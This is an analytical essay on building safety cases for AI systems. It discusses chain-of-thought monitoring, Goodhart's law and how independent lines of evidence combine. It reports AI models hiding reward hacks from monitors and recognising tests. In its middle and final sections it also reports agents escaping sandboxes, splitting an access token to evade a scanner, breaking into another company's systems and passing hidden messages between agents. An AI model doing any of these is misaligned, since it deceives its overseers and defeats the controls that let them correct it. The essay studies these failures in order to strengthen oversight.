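Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model takes a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, it often describes the shortcut in its reasoning. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch many of them. The monitor relies on the regularity that models usually write down the shortcuts they take.

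In October 2026, Google reported a case in which training weakened this regularity. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on a new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures, which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

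| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. To estimate the real change roughly, suppose that hacks rose in proportion to the features associated with them. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Those the model mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, while those it did not mention would rise from 11 to 46.

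Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in other models, but the result agrees with earlier work by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025). In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they penalised a different model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and found that it learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat.

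Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks something well may stop doing so once people reward the measure itself. In Google's case, the model could have avoided the penalty either by solving the task honestly or by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

Training against a monitor threatens a regularity more seriously than ordinary change does, because it selects for behaviour that the monitor misses. If a system's users change gradually, the monitor may become less accurate, but there is no particular reason for it to miss exactly the cases that matter. More data from before the training would not have helped, because even a million hacks, 89% of them mentioned, would only have given a very precise estimate of a rate that the training then changed.

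### Conditions for trusting a regularity

These cases suggest five conditions under which it is reasonable to rely on a regularity without a full theory. The conditions are an inference from the history, not an established standard. The good results people got with genetic algorithms and the tendency of AI models to mention their shortcuts illustrate how the conditions apply.

**Use stays within the tested range.** This condition is like an aircraft's operating limits, and the 3/n rule needs it too. Genetic algorithms met it poorly, because people applied them to thousands of new problems without a good way to tell whether a new problem resembled the ones on which the algorithm had succeeded. The record of success was also vague. Burjorjee counts an algorithm as adaptive if the population's average fitness consistently rises over several runs, and says that genetic algorithms often are. That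 is true, but it doesn't show that they will find a good solution, or find one faster than a hill climber.

For written reasoning, the range includes the model as well as the task. A rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor, especially if the new model has more control over what it writes. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had unusually strong control of this kind, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not exist yet.

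An observed regularity can support a safety argument without a complete theory when someone understands why the regularity holds and has tested that explanation. The explanation helps indicate where the regularity might stop holding. Users of genetic algorithms had an explanation, but nobody tested it for many years, and it gave them misplaced confidence about which problems would suit the algorithm. An untested explanation can be worse than none, since people who know they have no explanation may be more careful.

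A plausible mechanism for written reasoning is that a network can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so on hard problems it has to write down intermediate steps and use them later. An experimenter can test this by deleting or altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes. But the mechanism covers only shortcuts that take a lot of calculation, so it gives no reason to expect a model to mention an easy one. In Google's run, about one hack in nine went unmentioned from the start.

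**People used the regularity to make predictions, and the predictions came true.** Almost any set of past results will fit some pattern. A prediction is better evidence because it could have failed, as the Royal Road prediction did. The practical successes of genetic algorithms were mostly not predicted. People usually reported them afterward and had less reason to report failures. The forecast of GPT-4's loss is a much better example of a successful prediction.

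The most successful prediction about written reasoning so far concerns how the regularity fails. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that penalising the reasoning would teach models to hide their intentions, and Google's result fits that warning. A developer who wants to rely on a monitor could instead predict how well the regularity holds, by stating what share of deliberately planted shortcuts the monitor will catch and then counting how many it does.

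**Nothing optimises against the measure.** A genetic algorithm is itself an optimiser, so its users have often seen high scores achieved in ways they didn't intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples. In one, a researcher wanted simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by how fast they moved. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, briefly reaching a high speed. In another, a program that was supposed to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty list has nothing out of order. In both cases the fitness score rose, as it usually does, but it no longer measured what the researchers wanted.

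Google's run broke this condition by accident, through a penalty applied to the wrong text. Since this can happen even when a developer intends to leave the reasoning alone, somebody has to check that no part of the scoring depends on the reasoning. The dependence can be indirect, for example when developers repeatedly discard versions of a model that a monitor flags and keep the rest.

**People can notice errors and recover from them.** Unlike the other conditions, this one concerns the consequences of being wrong. Genetic algorithms usually meet it very well. The falling creatures did no harm because somebody looked at them. An engineer who gets a poor turbine design from a genetic algorithm can see its score, test it in a better simulation, and try another method before anyone builds the turbine.

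Whether an observed regularity is enough to support a safety argument for an AI model depends on what the model is allowed to do. If the model cheats on a programming exercise and doesn't mention it, the developer may overestimate its ability, but further tests can correct that mistake. If the model can change the software that monitors it, or copy itself to computers outside the developer's control, one unmentioned action might prevent any correction.

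Genetic algorithms reliably met only the last of these conditions, which was enough for most of their users. There is much less opportunity to recover from a mistake in an aeroplane in flight, so aviation puts a lot of effort into the other four. The same would be true of an AI system whose errors nobody could detect or reverse, and a good record would be a poor substitute for the tests, limits and physics that aviation relies on.

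## How should a safety case use theory and observed regularities?

A safety case for an AI system is an argument that may combine a theorem about one safeguard, test results, and a trend across earlier versions. It should show which part of the conclusion depends on which piece of evidence, so that a reader can work out how much of the conclusion still holds if one piece turns out to be wrong.

### The parts of a safety case

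A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system in a particular use, for example that a coding agent will destroy or leak a customer's data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. This claim is too broad to check all at once, so the developer divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough to support with a test, a proof or other evidence.

A safety case also needs an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims together establish the top claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim under investigation.

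Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Suppose the evidence is that the system failed a set of hacking tests. The developers would still have to argue that the tests were relevant and that a determined attacker could not get more out of the system than the testers did.

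A good case also records reasons for doubt. Users of Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases, call these defeaters. The developer should answer each defeater or list it as a remaining risk.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that is especially useful for theory. The developer lists every simplification in the case and justifies treating it as true enough for the decision at hand. For example, the theory of step sizes assumes that networks are infinitely wide. This is false, but true enough for choosing a step size. Nobody has shown that it is true enough for a claim about how rarely a network does something dangerous.

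Barrett and colleagues also worry that AI can now write safety cases that look coherent even though nobody understands them. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, predict how the system will behave and challenge the argument. The researchers have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them.

### What developers use as evidence

According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including car manufacturing and healthcare, later adopted them. Interest in applying them to the most capable AI systems grew in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases part of its research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind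 have since included them in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company protects against its own models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers of protection:

- alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend;
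- containment, which limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach;
- safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions;
- monitoring, with people ready to intervene.

During training, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. A model must also pass tests before employees can use it in their ordinary work, and some of these tests replay records of real programming sessions. All of this evidence comes from tests, attempted break-outs and monitoring, rather than from a theorem about the model or a theory of how it works.

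OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its training guidelines still include a good way to find faults. Bu reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone other than the case's author must write a report of objections to it, and the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If anyone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, the company is supposed to start a plan for pausing all related runs. Nobody in genetic algorithm research had the job of writing objections, which may be one reason the bandit argument went uncorrected for two decades.

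Feakins and colleagues mention two sketches of safety cases that the UK institute's researchers have published for others to build on. One is an inability argument, meant to show that a model lacks the skill to carry out serious cyberattacks. The other is a control argument, meant to show that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. Both depend heavily on what the developer can infer from tests.

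Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases too often amount to looking for problems shortly before release and not finding any. They argue that a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the developer retires the system, as in aviation, and that tests should be only part of the evidence. Otherwise it may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

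This advice is sound but harder to follow for AI than for aircraft. A developer who removes some dangerous material from the training data cannot calculate the effect the way an engineer can for a thicker wing spar. Evidence about how developers built a system is useful only if a theory or a well-tested regularity connects their decisions to the system's behaviour.

### Does a dangerous system need a theory?

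In his 2023 essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares testing a powerful AI system to testing whether Bob would abuse power as a country's dictator. The country first makes Bob the pretend dictator of his town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so the trial reveals little about what he would do with a real army. Similarly, Soares argues, an AI system that could overpower its developers would be in a situation that no safe test can fully reproduce. The developers could study similar situations in the laboratory, but they would need a theory of how the system thinks to know whether those situations are similar enough.

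Soares also thinks regulators cannot tell good safety arguments from bad ones without a mature science. For example, one company might point out that its model rarely says anything offensive, and another that its model has not yet managed to deceive people in tests. Teams could prove they understood AI by predicting strange failures, or by hand-writing programs that do part of what trained networks do. Regulators could then listen to the teams that had done this.

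Developers have mostly held instead that they can make systems safe by measuring and correcting them as they improve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so a developer should start with limited use, watch closely, and be ready to pause.

The post is about a model that could work on a problem for a very long time. Employees had told it to post the results of one test only to OpenAI's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and then published the results on the code-sharing site GitHub, following the test's instructions. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using an access token, so it split the token into two pieces and put them back together later. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures,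 and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions rather than single ones. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.

This is good evidence for the value of measurement, because existing theory probably would not have predicted the split token. A reader who replied to Soares made a similar point about the Wright brothers, who began with the accepted theory of flight, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own data with gliders. Genetic algorithm researchers also learned more from one simple hill climber than from years of relying on the building block hypothesis.

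Soares's argument still applies, because correction works only if people can stop the system and the damage is tolerable. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it. That leak was harmless. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

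Supporters of measurement can reply, with good reason, that a theory also has to work on the first attempt, and Soares accepts this. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries, but someone who used it to send a probe to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. A new theory of AI could fail in the same way when a system first has a real chance to take power. Soares also expects that research into how AI works would make it more powerful before making it safe. He therefore recommends stopping altogether and finding another route. He still held this view in 2025, when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

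I think the disagreement that matters for what a safety case needs is whether dangerous failures will first appear in milder forms, while people can still correct them.

OpenAI's incidents suggest that some will. But a model that recognises tests could behave well until the stakes are high, and under OpenAI's training guidelines, developers should watch for this.

OpenAI has also proposed that developers stop at agreed thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before they continue. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. A trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help determine when a model has reached a threshold. This use of a trend is sensible because the trend helps set when to check for safety and isn't treated as evidence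 of safety. The proposal leaves open where the threshold should be and how to pass the check.

Barrett and colleagues applied their method to the argument of Soares and Yudkowsky's book as an extreme case. They concluded that a safety case can rest on direct measurements of the system where uncertainty is low, but may have to rely more on theoretical arguments where it is very high. Those arguments still need a connection to established facts. Choosing tasks within the range where a theory has worked limits the risk of relying on it. Soares's essay gives the good example of Newtonian mechanics, which is true enough for putting a satellite into orbit.

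### A case with a theorem, a test record and a trend

Consider the top claim that a coding agent causes serious failures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. All the figures here are invented. A separate program, the guard, examines what the agent is about to do and blocks harmful actions. A serious failure happens only if the agent attempts something harmful and the guard misses it, so

failure rate = rate of harmful attempts × share of attempts that the guard misses.

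The case has three supports.

- The test record: the agent made no harmful attempt in 6,000 independent tasks that resembled real use. By the 3/n rule, the rate of attempts is below 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence.
- The theorem: testers planted 600 harmful actions, and the guard missed 5% of them. A standard theorem about random samples adds √(ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 600)), or 5 percentage points. The guard therefore misses at most 10% of attempts from the same source, again with 95% confidence.
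- The trend: in a stress test designed to provoke harmful attempts, their rate has halved with each of the last four versions. The developer infers that future updates will be no worse than the version it tested.

Multiplying the two limits gives a failure rate of at most 1 in 20,000, half of what the top claim allows. There is at most a 10% chance that at least one of the limits is wrong for statistical reasons. The next table shows what happens if the case contains one of the four faults of genetic algorithm theory.

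| Fault | Check that would expose it | Limit that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem concerns the wrong quantity | Ask whether it would hold for a useless guard | 1 in 2,000 |
| The proof contains an error | Have a proof checker or another mathematician go through it | About 1 in 14,000 |
| The theorem relies on an unchecked assumption | Try the guard on the agent's own harmful attempts | About 1 in 3,600 |
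| Nobody has tested the explanation of the trend | Write new stress tests after training ends | 1 in 20,000 for this version, none for updates |

For the first fault, suppose the theorem guarantees only that the guard is wrong about at most 1% of all actions, harmful or not. Far fewer than 1% of actions are harmful, so a guard that approved everything would meet this guarantee. Like the schema theorem, this theorem is true even when what it describes is useless, so the test record is the safety case's only remaining evidence.

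For the second, suppose the developer tried 1,000 guards on the same 600 planted actions and kept the best one. The formula assumes a single guard chosen in advance, but the best of 1,000 may have scored well partly by luck. The correct formula uses ln(1,000/0.05) instead of ln(1/0.05), which raises the limit on missed attempts from 10% to about 14%. The top claim still holds, with a smaller margin. A proof checker would catch the mistake only if the formal statement included how the developer chose the guard.

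The third fault is that the theorem, though true, covers only attempts that resemble the planted ones. The agent might instead split a harmful action into steps that look harmless, as OpenAI's model did. If half of its attempts take this form and the guard misses all of those, the guard could miss up to 55% of attempts overall. To check this, the developer would probably have to provoke attempts, because even at a rate of 1 in 2,000, it would take 60,000 ordinary tasks to collect about 30 examples.

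The developer might attribute the trend to newer versions understanding instructions better, but it could also come from training each version on the failures that the same stress test found in the previous one. If the improvement disappears on new stress tests, the developer no longer has a reason to expect the next update to be as safe. The developer can still make the top claim about the current version and can repeat the 6,000 tasks after each update.

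The error in the proof does the least damage here, although a worse error could have done more.

### When lines of evidence share an assumption

The test record and the trend are good evidence about real use only if the agent behaves there as it does in tests. If it recognises tests and behaves well in them, both will look excellent whatever it does elsewhere, and the developer will have no upper bound on how often it attempts harm. If the agent attempted something harmful in every task, a guard that misses 10% of attempts would let through a serious failure in 1 use in 10. A false assumption about the agent's behaviour outside tests can therefore weaken the safety case far more than any single fault in the table.

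In that case, every support was necessary. A developer may instead have several arguments, each sufficient by itself. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being misleading for reasons specific to it. Suppose also that they may share an assumption with a 5% chance of being false, and that all of them are misleading if it is.

| Number of arguments | Chance that all are misleading, no shared assumption | Chance that all are misleading, shared assumption |
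|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

A second argument helps a lot even if it shares the assumption, because it protects against mistakes in the first. A third adds very little, and no number of further arguments can bring the risk below 5%. A developer with two arguments would do better to investigate the assumption than to add a third. If this reduced the chance that the assumption is false to 1%, the overall risk would fall from 6% to about 2%.

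Genetic algorithm theory had the same weakness. The schema theorem, the bandit argument and the estimate that a population processes N³ schemata were reasons to expect good search only if a schema's average fitness in the population indicates where better strings are. They seemed to support one another, but in the needle example that condition is false, so none of them is a reason to expect good search.

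Safeguards can share an assumption too. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI meant to keep its agents separate from one another and from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents defeated both separations through one internal service that the company used to fetch software packages. They left files there as messages for one another and reached the internet through it. A safety case that counted the two separations as independent would have been wrong, and listing the components each relied on could have shown why. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent.
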